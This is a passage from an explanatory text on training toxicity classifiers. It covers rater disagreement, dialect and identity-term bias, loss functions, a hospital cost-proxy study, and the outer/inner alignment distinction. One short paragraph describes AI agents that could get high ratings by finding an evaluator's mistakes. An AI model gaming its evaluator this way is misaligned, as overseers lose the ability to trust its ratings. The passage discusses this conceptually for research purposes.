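Suppose two raters each flag 10 out of 100 comments as toxic, and 5 of the comments they flag are the same. They agree on 5 toxic comments and 85 harmless ones, which is 90 per cent. If each had flagged 10 comments at random, both would have flagged about 1 and both would have passed about 81, so they would have agreed on about 82 per cent by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had flagged half the comments and they still agreed on 90 per cent, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

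Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic, measures agreement among more than two raters. Kumar and colleagues used it to check whether people who rate the same comments give the same reasons, such as "insult" or "threat". The typical group of five reached only 0.10. Raters agreed more often that a comment was toxic than on why it was.

A low kappa is a reason to look at the comments, but a high one can come from a uniform pool of raters. For the remark about the minority, 24 of the 45 pairs of raters agree, or 53 per cent. If the team dropped the two raters who belong to that minority as unreliable, 21 of the remaining 28 pairs would agree, or 75 per cent. The labels would look better, but the team would have lost the only informed objections. An entrance test can also exclude such raters without the team noticing. Applicants for Jigsaw's study had to get at least 75 per cent on 50 screening questions.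 The researchers omitted ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying so as not to impose a right answer.

### Identity, experience and belief

That study had three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had picked two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

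The pools' ratings differed little on average. The odds that the control pool called a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. On about 12 per cent of comments, however, a specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. Of the comments with such gaps, 71 per cent mentioned an identity, compared with about 50 per cent of comments without any gap.

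Some of the most extreme cases show why. One comment pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white, and added "Jus' sayin'". All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another complained that people would call a white man who had shot two police officers mentally ill rather than a terrorist. Every control rater called that comment toxic, and no African American rater did. Four of the five control raters also called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. Chance probably accounts for a good deal of the 12 per cent, though, because an average of five people's ratings is noisy. Comparing two control pools would have shown how much.

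Kumar and colleagues cast a wider net. They asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each, from a collection of 107,620 posts on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They deliberately included many posts that people were likely to dispute, and raters gave differing answers on 85 per cent of the collection. The researchers then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant:

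| Trait of the rater | Odds, compared with people without it |
|---|---|
| Religion very important (against not important) | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 |
| Parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.78 |

Odds 1.64 times as high would raise a rater's chance of calling a comment toxic from 20 per cent to 29 per cent. Men and women did not differ significantly. The figures for experience are less reliable than the others, because people reported their experience after rating the comments, and the rating may have affected what they remembered.

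LGBTQ raters differed from other raters far more in Kumar and colleagues' study than in Jigsaw's. The two studies used different comments, but they also recruited raters differently. Jigsaw's raters had all passed a test on a shared definition, while Kumar and colleagues wanted people's own views. Training raters on a definition probably narrows the differences between them, which is good if the definition is right.

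Raters' beliefs can matter more than their identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, of which five were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five were merely vulgar. The raters also completed questionnaires, including one measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher on it tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The raters' race made a much smaller difference. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, the link with racist beliefs was weaker but in the same direction.

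The same paper is often cited for a second finding, that people with racist beliefs rate African American English as more toxic, but the evidence for this one is weaker. In the larger group of raters, racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with calling the dialect posts racist and no significant link with calling them offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) nevertheless presents the two findings as equally firm. Black and white raters also did not differ significantly on these posts, so a team that recruits by race alone may get less variety of judgement than it expects.

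### How a dialect came to count as abuse

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans. Some of its ordinary phrases contain words that other speakers consider rude. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent, though speakers of the dialect understand the second as harmless.

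The researchers traced the problem to the labels. Two widely used collections held about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled. The researchers estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the second. These correlations alone don't prove that the raters were wrong, since the collectors might have gathered a larger share of hostile tweets in African American English than in other dialects.

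Next they trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had *not* labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3 per cent of those in African American English, against 9.0 per cent of those in English more typical of white Americans. The second wrongly flagged 26.0 and 4.5 per cent as abusive. These are errors even by the raters' own standard, so the classifiers added bias to whatever was in the labels. This bias did not show in overall accuracy. The first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3 per cent) than on the others (87.5 per cent), because raters had called most of the African American English tweets in that collection offensive and the classifier did the same.

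The pattern carried over to tweets from elsewhere. When the researchers ran the first classifier on a collection of 56 million tweets, it gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7 per cent for African American English and 18.5 per cent for white-aligned English. For people who had stated their own race, the figures were 20.0 per cent for African Americans and 13.5 per cent for white users. To read these gaps as bias, one has to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, and the researchers openly made that assumption. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the same kind of bias in all of them. (Such a classifier can pass the bias on when developers use it to filter a language model's training text.)

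Sap and colleagues then tested whether raters would answer differently if they knew about the dialect. They took 1,351 tweets and recruited separate crowd workers for three versions of the task. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to think of dialect as a clue to the writer's race. The third group had instructions to consider the writer's likely race directly. These are the shares of "yes" answers for the tweets in African American English:

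| Question | Tweet only | Dialect given | Race given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Everyone saw the same tweets, so the extra information changed the labels. Both kinds of information made a significant difference to answers to the first question, but only race did for the second. It is less clear whether the new labels were better. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have avoided answering "yes" so as not to seem prejudiced. The researchers could have compared the answers with those of a panel of people who speak the dialect. They also didn't train a classifier on the new labels.

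A team that already has biased labels can try to correct the classifier instead. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic text while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. It wrongly flagged far fewer tweets in that dialect and lost little overall performance. This method costs less than collecting new labels, but it can't add judgements that no rater made, such as recognising an insult that only speakers of the dialect would notice. Hiring experts doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites a finding by Davidson and colleagues that a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist at nearly twice the rate of other tweets.

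### Predicting the raters one by one

The simplest way to preserve disagreement among raters is to train a classifier on the full spread of their answers. It might then predict that 60 per cent of raters will call a comment toxic, 30 per cent will not and 10 per cent will be unsure. But like the share in the first table, the spread doesn't show who gave which answer.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tackles this by predicting each rater's judgements separately. It uses the large collection by Kumar and colleagues, which records traits such as raters' age, race, gender and politics. Like a film recommendation service, the system estimates how a person would rate a new comment from their other ratings and those of similar people. A moderator then fills twelve seats on an imaginary jury, by group or by individual. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages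 the predicted ratings within each one, and returns the median of these averages.

On a scale from 0 to 4, these predictions differed from a rater's real answer by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the average error was 1.12 with the standard classifier and 0.65 with the jury system. Predictions based only on a rater's groups were off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from treating people as individuals. Kumar and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they adjusted Perspective's threshold. Accuracy rose from 0.37 to at most 0.44 when they adjusted it for a demographic group, and to 0.68 when they adjusted it for each person. The 0.68 is probably too high, because they seem to have fitted each person's threshold to the same few answers that they then used to test it.

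The jury system also lets a moderator see how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors. Suppose that members of the minority would always call the remark about them in the first table toxic, and outsiders would do so one time in eight. A jury of five members and seven outsiders would give an average of 0.49. With six of each, the average would be 0.56, and the remark would be labelled toxic.

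Eighteen moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch designed juries of raters. In the 16 cases that the researchers could analyse, the juries had 2.9 times the original rater pool's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. The new juries changed 14 per cent of the classifier's decisions. The choice of raters therefore affects the classifier's decisions, but the researchers had no record of harm with which to test whether the changes protected people better. The jurors were also simulations of real people, who had mostly rated about 20 comments each and had not agreed to serve as jurors.

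Another remedy corrects the classifier's reported accuracy without changing the classifier. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimate how often an answer is a slip rather than the rater's usual view, based on how often raters contradicted themselves when they answered the same question more than once. They remove the estimated slips and compare the classifier's decision with every rater's usual view instead of with one combined label. For the remark about the minority, a classifier that returns "not toxic" matches the majority label. If all ten answers reflect the raters' usual views, it matches seven of the ten raters and neither of the two who belong to the minority.

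They applied this to Jigsaw's public competition data, where models had reached a *ROC AUC* of 0.95. This is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. After the correction, even a classifier that predicted every combined label correctly would reach only 0.73. Better training can't raise that limit, which comes from disagreement among the raters. The corrected figure is worth reporting beside the usual one, though on its own it doesn't show whose judgements the classifier repeatedly contradicts.

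### Mistakes, unclear rules and real differences

Some dissenting answers aren't worth keeping, because the rater misread the instructions or stopped paying attention. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement that call for different responses. If raters misunderstood the task, the team should train them better. If the written policy is unclear, the team should rewrite it. If raters hold different values, better instructions won't help, and somebody has to decide whose view should count and for what.

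To tell these apart, the researchers fit a small set of readable rules to each rater's past answers, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon". They then compare one person's rules with another's, or with rules fitted to experts' answers. They tried this on 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. The rules showed that some raters had misread the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply, and had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the *user* wrote. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request. The experts had accepted such replies, and the policy did not settle whether they were safe. Groups of raters also differed. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended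 to accept it.

The rules show what a rater reacts to, but a person still has to decide whether that reaction is a mistake or a conviction. Oesterling and colleagues concede that unclear wording and differing values are often hard to separate, since any clarification of a word like "equality" favours some people's understanding of it. They tested the rules mainly on language models acting as raters, and the rules correctly predicted 71 to 91 per cent of those models' answers. Comments on a news site might need quite different rules.

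*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a rater's answer as the true label plus three kinds of error: one from the difficulty of the text, one from the rater's lasting habits, and one from passing circumstances such as tiredness. A second version of the model allows the true label itself to differ from rater to rater, and the paper offers a test of which version suits a given task. It demonstrates the test on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, so it is still unclear which version would suit judgements of toxicity. The model suggests that showing some comments to the same raters twice, a few weeks apart, would be an inexpensive way for a newspaper to distinguish raters who waver from those who steadily disagree.

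### One rule for everybody

Even a platform that could perfectly predict how raters would disagree must still decide whether to keep a comment or remove it, as Gordon and colleagues stress in their work on accuracy. Personal filters avoid this single decision only where hiding a comment is enough. A reader who dislikes swearing can hide it without affecting anyone else. Hiding the comment about Samira's walk home would not be enough, because she would only know less about the man who had watched her.

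Removing a comment can also affect people outside the targeted group, including its writer and readers who wanted to follow the argument. In Jigsaw's study, all five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, said that a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour was toxic. Some religious readers would feel that removing it harmed them. A site can't settle the matter by favouring whoever objects most readily, because in the survey by Kumar and colleagues the strongly religious were even quicker to call comments toxic than LGBTQ people were. Whoever chooses a jury also has power over the result. A moderator with a tool that shows which jury would reverse a decision could keep changing the jurors until they gave the answer the moderator wanted. A majority vote at least follows a rule fixed in advance and counts every rater equally.

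Combined judgements reflect only the raters in the pool. The initial pool in Gordon and colleagues' jury study was 74 per cent white, mostly because of who happened to be working on one crowd-work site. A team that takes a majority vote has therefore also chosen a jury, without checking who is on it. Asking the people most affected also burdens them, because they must spend their working hours reading abuse about themselves. Jigsaw's researchers limited this burden by capping comments that Perspective scored above 0.6 at 30 per cent of the total.

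Much of the conflict eases once a team asks separately how badly a comment is likely to hurt someone and whether the site should allow it. A toxicity label combines these questions, but raters treat them separately. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 30 per cent of people would not have removed any comment they saw, and a tenth of those people had rated at least one "extremely toxic". People who resemble the person addressed may know more about how much a comment will hurt, so outvoting them discards evidence. The writer and the other readers also have a legitimate interest in whether the site allows the comment.

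Samira's newspaper could put its question about fear to people who have been harassed or followed, and keep their answers separate from other raters' answers. The editors would need to publish a rule for cases where those people are afraid for her and the other raters are not.

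## Choosing the loss function and knowing what it teaches

Samira's newspaper now has several thousand comments with ten answers each. A program can learn from those answers only through a loss function, and the usual one for labels with two values is *cross-entropy*.

### The score that cross-entropy favours

For a single answer, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to that answer. If the classifier's toxicity score is s, the loss is −log s when the rater says "toxic" and −log(1 − s) when the rater says "not toxic". With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the rater says "toxic" and 2.30 if the rater says "not toxic", so confident mistakes produce large losses.

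If a share p of the raters call a comment toxic, the average loss for that comment is:

L(s) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

This is lowest where a small change in s no longer alters it, which means that the slope is zero:

−p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = 0, and therefore s = p

The score with the lowest average loss is the share of raters who call the comment toxic. Three raters in ten called the reply about Mill Lane toxic, so its average loss is 0.76 at a score of 0.1, 0.61 at 0.3 and 0.69 at 0.5. Training can't reduce this comment's average loss below 0.61, because the raters disagree.

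Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest when the score s equals p, the fraction of raters who object, so choosing between them doesn't change what a perfect classifier would output. But the average absolute error is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, which is lowest at a score of 0 whenever fewer than half the raters object, so it trains the classifier to predict the majority's opinion.

Cross-entropy does nearly the same if the team trains on majority labels. Take a comment that 30 per cent of a large pool would call toxic. If ten raters are drawn from that pool, six or more would call it toxic only about 5 per cent of the time, so the score that minimises the expected loss is about 0.05 instead of 0.3. Website operators who read the score as the share of people who would object need to know which kind of label the builders used.

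Majority labels have the advantage of removing most careless clicks, although they also remove informed dissent. Suppose that 1 per cent of comments are toxic, that attentive raters would all agree on which ones, and that everybody presses the wrong button one time in ten. The share of "toxic" answers is then 0.9 for toxic comments and 0.1 for harmless ones. A perfect predictor of single answers would give an average score of 0.108, more than ten times the true share of toxic comments. Chew and colleagues cite a general result by Gruber and colleagues (2023) that training on labels with errors produces a systematic bias even if the individual errors follow no pattern.

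### Splitting the error in two

To compare a score with harm, let h be the chance that a comment injures somebody in the way the team has defined. The total error then splits into two parts:

score − h = (score − p) + (p − h)

The p's cancel, so this holds for every comment. The first bracket is the gap between score and label, and the second is the gap between label and harm. The loss contains the score and the raters' answers but not h, so training can reduce only the first bracket.

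Three invented comments illustrate the consequences. In the first, a man congratulates an old friend with a string of obscenities. In the second, a writer politely urges landlords not to rent flats to members of a minority. In the third, a stranger threatens to burn down a woman's house.

| Comment | Score | Share of raters, p | Chance of harm, h | Score − p | p − h | Score − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
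| Obscene congratulations | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| Polite call for exclusion | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.05 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Threat of arson | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

If the team collects more labels and buys a larger model until every score equals p, the score rises to 0.80 for the congratulations, falls to 0.30 for the call for exclusion, and rises to 0.95 for the threat. All three scores are now further from the chance of harm than before, although the classifier has improved by every measure the team can compute. With other figures, some scores would have moved closer. The two gaps can have opposite signs, so closing one may increase the total error.

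The perfect predictor also ranks the congratulations above the call for exclusion. Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.80 removes the friendly message and leaves up the harmful one, and a threshold low enough to remove the harmful message removes the friendly one too. The threat ranks first by both raters' opinions and harm, so the classifier would score very well on a test set made up mostly of threats and harmless small talk, and the test would not reveal the problem.

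The subtraction shouldn't be taken too literally, because an opinion held by 30 per cent of raters is not the same as a 30 per cent chance of injury. The order of the comments is safer to interpret than the size of the gaps. A chance of harm also leaves out severity, so a spoiled evening counts the same as being driven from one's home.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the avoidable loss that remains after training into three errors. *Approximation error* arises because a model of limited size can't represent the ideal scores, and a larger model reduces it. *Estimation error* arises because the model learns from a finite sample, and more labelled comments reduce it. *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best settings, and more computing reduces it. None can be negative, and in practice none reaches zero. The paper treats a badly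 specified objective as a separate fault that would remain even if all three errors were zero. More data helps with that fault only if the new data carry a different label.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Nobody has recorded the harm done by each comment in a large collection. The nearest equivalent is a medical study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the American hospital software that used patients' costs as a proxy for need. They had its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, along with what each patient later cost and how ill each patient was. They could therefore measure both the gap between the scores and cost and the gap between the scores and illness.

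The software's scores were close to the label for both groups, so anyone who tested it against that label would have found it fair to both. Among patients with a middling score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

At the score that put patients into the extra-care programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the software did not use race as an input. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off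 with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three models of their own with the same method and the same inputs, and changed only the label. For each model, they looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top group | Black share of the top group |
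|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models' predictions correlated highly, and each model did reasonably well even on the outcomes it was not trained to predict. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first label to the last. A high correlation between a proxy and the real target is therefore weak reassurance when a decision affects only the very top of the ranking, as it does in moderators' queues.

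Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors helped decide who enrolled, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to replace the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the rest of the system the same. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

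The number of illnesses is also a proxy, because the programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most, but it is closer to that purpose than cost is. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings supported the same conclusion. A comment site has no such records unless it asks people what happened to them. It can still repeat the easier part of the experiment by training one model on labels for rudeness and an identical model on labels for fear, then comparing the hundred highest-scoring comments from each. If the two lists barely overlap, the choice of question probably matters more than any improvement to either model, but the comparison won't show which list contains more harm.

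### How the word "gay" became a signal of abuse

Jigsaw's early classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The score probably didn't match the label raters would give, since few would call that sentence toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced such errors to the 127,820 Wikipedia comments used for training. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also far more common in toxic comments than in comments overall, while "feminist" was equally common in both.

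In their test sample, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, about 58 per cent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58). A classifier has to give the same score to all comments that it can't tell apart, and cross-entropy is lowest when that score is the average of their labels. If a classifier could detect only whether a comment contained "gay", the score that minimised cross-entropy for comments with the word would be about 0.58.

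Researchers call this kind of reliance on a correlation a *shortcut*. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that fails to recognise insects on unusual backgrounds because the insects in its training pictures usually sat on leaves. A shortcut lowers the loss as long as new data resemble the training data, but it fails when a sentence contains the word but isn't abusive, or is abusive but doesn't contain the word. Most of the bias against African American English came instead from raters who had called harmless tweets offensive, so a classifier that predicted their labels perfectly would still have been biased.

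Dixon and colleagues tried to break the correlation by adding harmless text that contained the affected words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic, and raters agreed for 99.5 per cent of a sample of 1,000. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the team balanced the data separately for each range of lengths. They also trained a model with 4,620 random passages to check that any improvement came from the choice of words and not from the extra text.

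They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". For each term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell by 29 per cent with the chosen passages and rose by 5 per cent with the random ones. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the ROC AUC (the chance that a toxic comment outscores a harmless one) was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it, so this usual test could not be used to find the fault or the improvement.

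Other repairs change the loss or the labels. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes a method that estimates how much each identity term contributes to a score and adds a penalty to the loss when that contribution is large. This trains the model to rely more on the rest of the sentence. If the penalty is too heavy, the model may miss real attacks, because a sentence like "I hate all …" attacks a minority only if the missing word names one.

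In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Jigsaw's researchers trained a separate model on the labels from each of three rater pools. They checked how well each model ranked toxic comments without a given term above harmless comments with it. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", but only slightly better for "gay". The model trained on African American raters' labels did better for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Changing the raters can therefore weaken a model's association between one term and toxicity while strengthening it for another.

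*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built using the repair by Dixon and colleagues. The sixth model was less likely to give high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", but some of the bias remained.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. Changing only a word for a majority group to "gay" raised a sentence's score by 0.24 on average. They also read a sample of the harmless texts that each service had flagged. Sentences that merely named a group made up 6 per cent of Perspective's errors and between 15 and 27 per cent of the other services'. This fits the idea that Jigsaw's repair worked, though the figures are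 shares of each service's errors and don't show how often it made them. The data were still imbalanced. In HateXplain, a widely used collection, raters had labelled 85 per cent of the sentences containing such neutral group names as hate speech.

Shortcuts cause missed attacks as well as false alarms. ToxiGen is a collection of largely machine-written statements, some harmless and others that demean groups without using slurs. Perspective missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Perspective's ROC AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements. Across the five services, innocent words such as "lucky" and "health" helped push hateful statements below the threshold. Correcting this would require training data with subtle attacks that raters had labelled correctly, and adding harmless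 sentences about gay people would not help.

Newer systems based on language models have trouble with reclaimed slurs too. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight of them, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. Both gaps may contribute to these failures, because a system can miss a slur's context and can also have learned from people outside the community.

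### Making some mistakes cost more

The editors may feel that missing a threat is much worse than flagging a joke. An obvious way to act on this is to multiply the loss by some weight, w, whenever the label is "toxic". The best score is then no longer p:

s = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 99, a comment that 1 per cent of raters call toxic should score 0.50, and one that 30 per cent call toxic should score 0.98. The obscene congratulations, at 80 per cent, should score 0.997. The score always rises with the share of raters who call a comment toxic, so no weight can make the polite call for exclusion score higher than the congratulations. Weighting increases the penalty for missing comments that raters call toxic, including those they call toxic by mistake.

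A team can also train with plain cross-entropy and apply this formula to the scores afterwards. The results would be identical if the classifier learned perfectly. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested which approach works better for real classifiers, which learn imperfectly. They used chest X-rays, where missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, and a standard set of photographs. In each test they gave one category 99 times the weight of any other, trained five models each way and compared them on the weighted loss.

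After adjustment, the models trained without weights had a lower weighted loss on average in every test, even though they had been trained on a different loss. It was 7 per cent lower for pneumonia, 27 per cent lower for pictures of cats and only 1.4 per cent lower for another lung condition. The benefit was smaller or absent in the final yes-or-no decisions. The value of those decisions, counted with the same weights, rose by 5.8 per cent for pneumonia and 0.1 per cent for cats, and did not change for two of the other conditions in the X-ray tests. The adjustment is essential, because without it these models did considerably worse than those trained with weights.

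This happens because a heavily weighted loss depends very little on fine distinctions. For example, a classifier might be trained on equal numbers of comments with a p of 0.3 and a p of 0.8 that it can't yet tell apart. Under plain cross-entropy, the ideal scores are 0.3 and 0.8, and learning the difference lowers the average loss by 0.13. With a weight of 99, the ideal scores are 0.98 and 0.997, so the classifier can give every comment about 0.99 and be nearly right. If the weights are scaled to average 1, learning the difference lowers the loss by only 0.005, about 27 times less. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the loss, so it does little to teach a distinction that barely lowers it. Multiplying both weights by a larger number wouldn't help, because engineers would have to shorten each training step to match.

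Autor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between learning to distinguish cases and choosing what to output for them, which training does at the same time. Weighting the loss leads to the right choice of output but can interfere with learning to distinguish cases.

It is uncertain how well this applies to toxicity. None of the tests used text. Each involved many categories, and the researchers suspect that the effect grows with the number of categories, whereas toxicity labels usually have two. Their theory also has an exception: a weighted loss can be *more* sensitive to small differences when the probabilities are extreme, and most comments on a news site have a p close to zero. But plain training still did better on the X-rays, even though only 0.3 per cent of the training images showed pneumonia. A newspaper can find out which method works better for its own comments by training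 both ways. Plain training also lets editors change the adjustment or the threshold without retraining the model if they change their minds about how serious a missed threat is.

### Whether a loss has to state the goal

*Outer alignment* is AI safety researchers' term for whether a training objective captures what its designers want. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, contrasts it with *inner alignment*, which is whether a trained system actually aims at the objective it was given. Training a classifier to predict raters' labels when the purpose is to prevent harm is a clear failure of outer alignment, because there is a gap between the labels and the harm.

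The gap between score and label fits the term "inner alignment" less well. As originally defined, inner alignment concerns systems that have goals, and a toxicity classifier has none. Maier and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any difference between the trained model and the best possible one. Even with this looser definition, the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, a warning also found on LessWrong. The "gay" shortcut can be seen as a failure of the model, which didn't learn what raters would say, or of the objective, because the team calculated the loss on an unbalanced collection of comments and the shortcut lowered it.

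*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, which argues for dropping this way of thinking in most situations, objects that a trained model need not pursue its loss at all. Training uses the loss to change a network's settings. What the network does afterwards depends on those settings, and many different settings can give a low loss on the same data. This is clearly true of classifiers. A trained toxicity model doesn't calculate a loss when it scores a comment, and the real model's score for "I am a gay man" showed that it had not reached the ideal s = p. A team therefore can't learn what its classifier does by reading the loss function. It has to test the classifier, including on sentences that use a suspicious word without the abuse that usually surrounds it.

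The essay also argues that a loss can be useful without expressing the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. The X-ray results support this. Models trained with a loss that ignored the harm of a missed diagnosis did better, once adjusted, on a measure that counted that harm. Jigsaw's repair is another example. Training on some encyclopaedia articles made its toxicity classifier fairer to people who mention that they are gay, even though nobody wanted a classifier for such articles.

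The essay mainly criticizes a plan for AI agents in which a system searches for actions that an evaluator will rate highly, and so can get high ratings by finding the evaluator's mistakes. A classifier that scores comments doesn't search this way, although strong selection on its scores can expose the same mistakes. The objection shows that a classifier's loss can differ from the goal, but the labels still have to contain information about the goal. In the hospital study, the researchers kept the loss and the model and changed only what the model predicted, which removed most of the bias. No loss function could have recovered illness from costs alone, because equally ill patients had cost different amounts.

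This gives a team more freedom than it would have if it needed a perfect objective. Samira's newspaper could first train a model on a large public collection of rudeness labels, which would teach it a good deal about how people write comments. It could then train the model further on the newspaper's own smaller set of answers about fear, and finally adjust the scores using readers' reports of what had happened to them. No step uses a loss that fully measures the harm, and only the last uses any record of it.

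## Setting a threshold and reading the score

No matter how Samira's newspaper trains its classifier, the editors will see only a number beside each comment. To decide what to do with a comment that scores 0.7, they need to know what the 0.7 means.

### What 0.7 stands for

Jigsaw interprets a Perspective score of 0.8 to mean that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. The score therefore doesn't measure the chance that a comment will cause harm or, as Rieder and Skop point out, its severity. For example, "Oh, grow up" should score 0.9 if nine in ten readers find it slightly rude, while a veiled threat should score 0.5 if only half of them recognise it.

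A score can be misleading even as a prediction of readers' opinions. A classifier is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 70 per cent of the texts it scores 0.7 are positive. It can be well calibrated on one stream of text and badly calibrated on another. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that hardly any comment section has.

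To see why this matters, take a classifier that catches 80 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Here is what it does with 100,000 texts:

| | Half are toxic | 1 per cent are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 40,000 | 800 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 2,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 14% |

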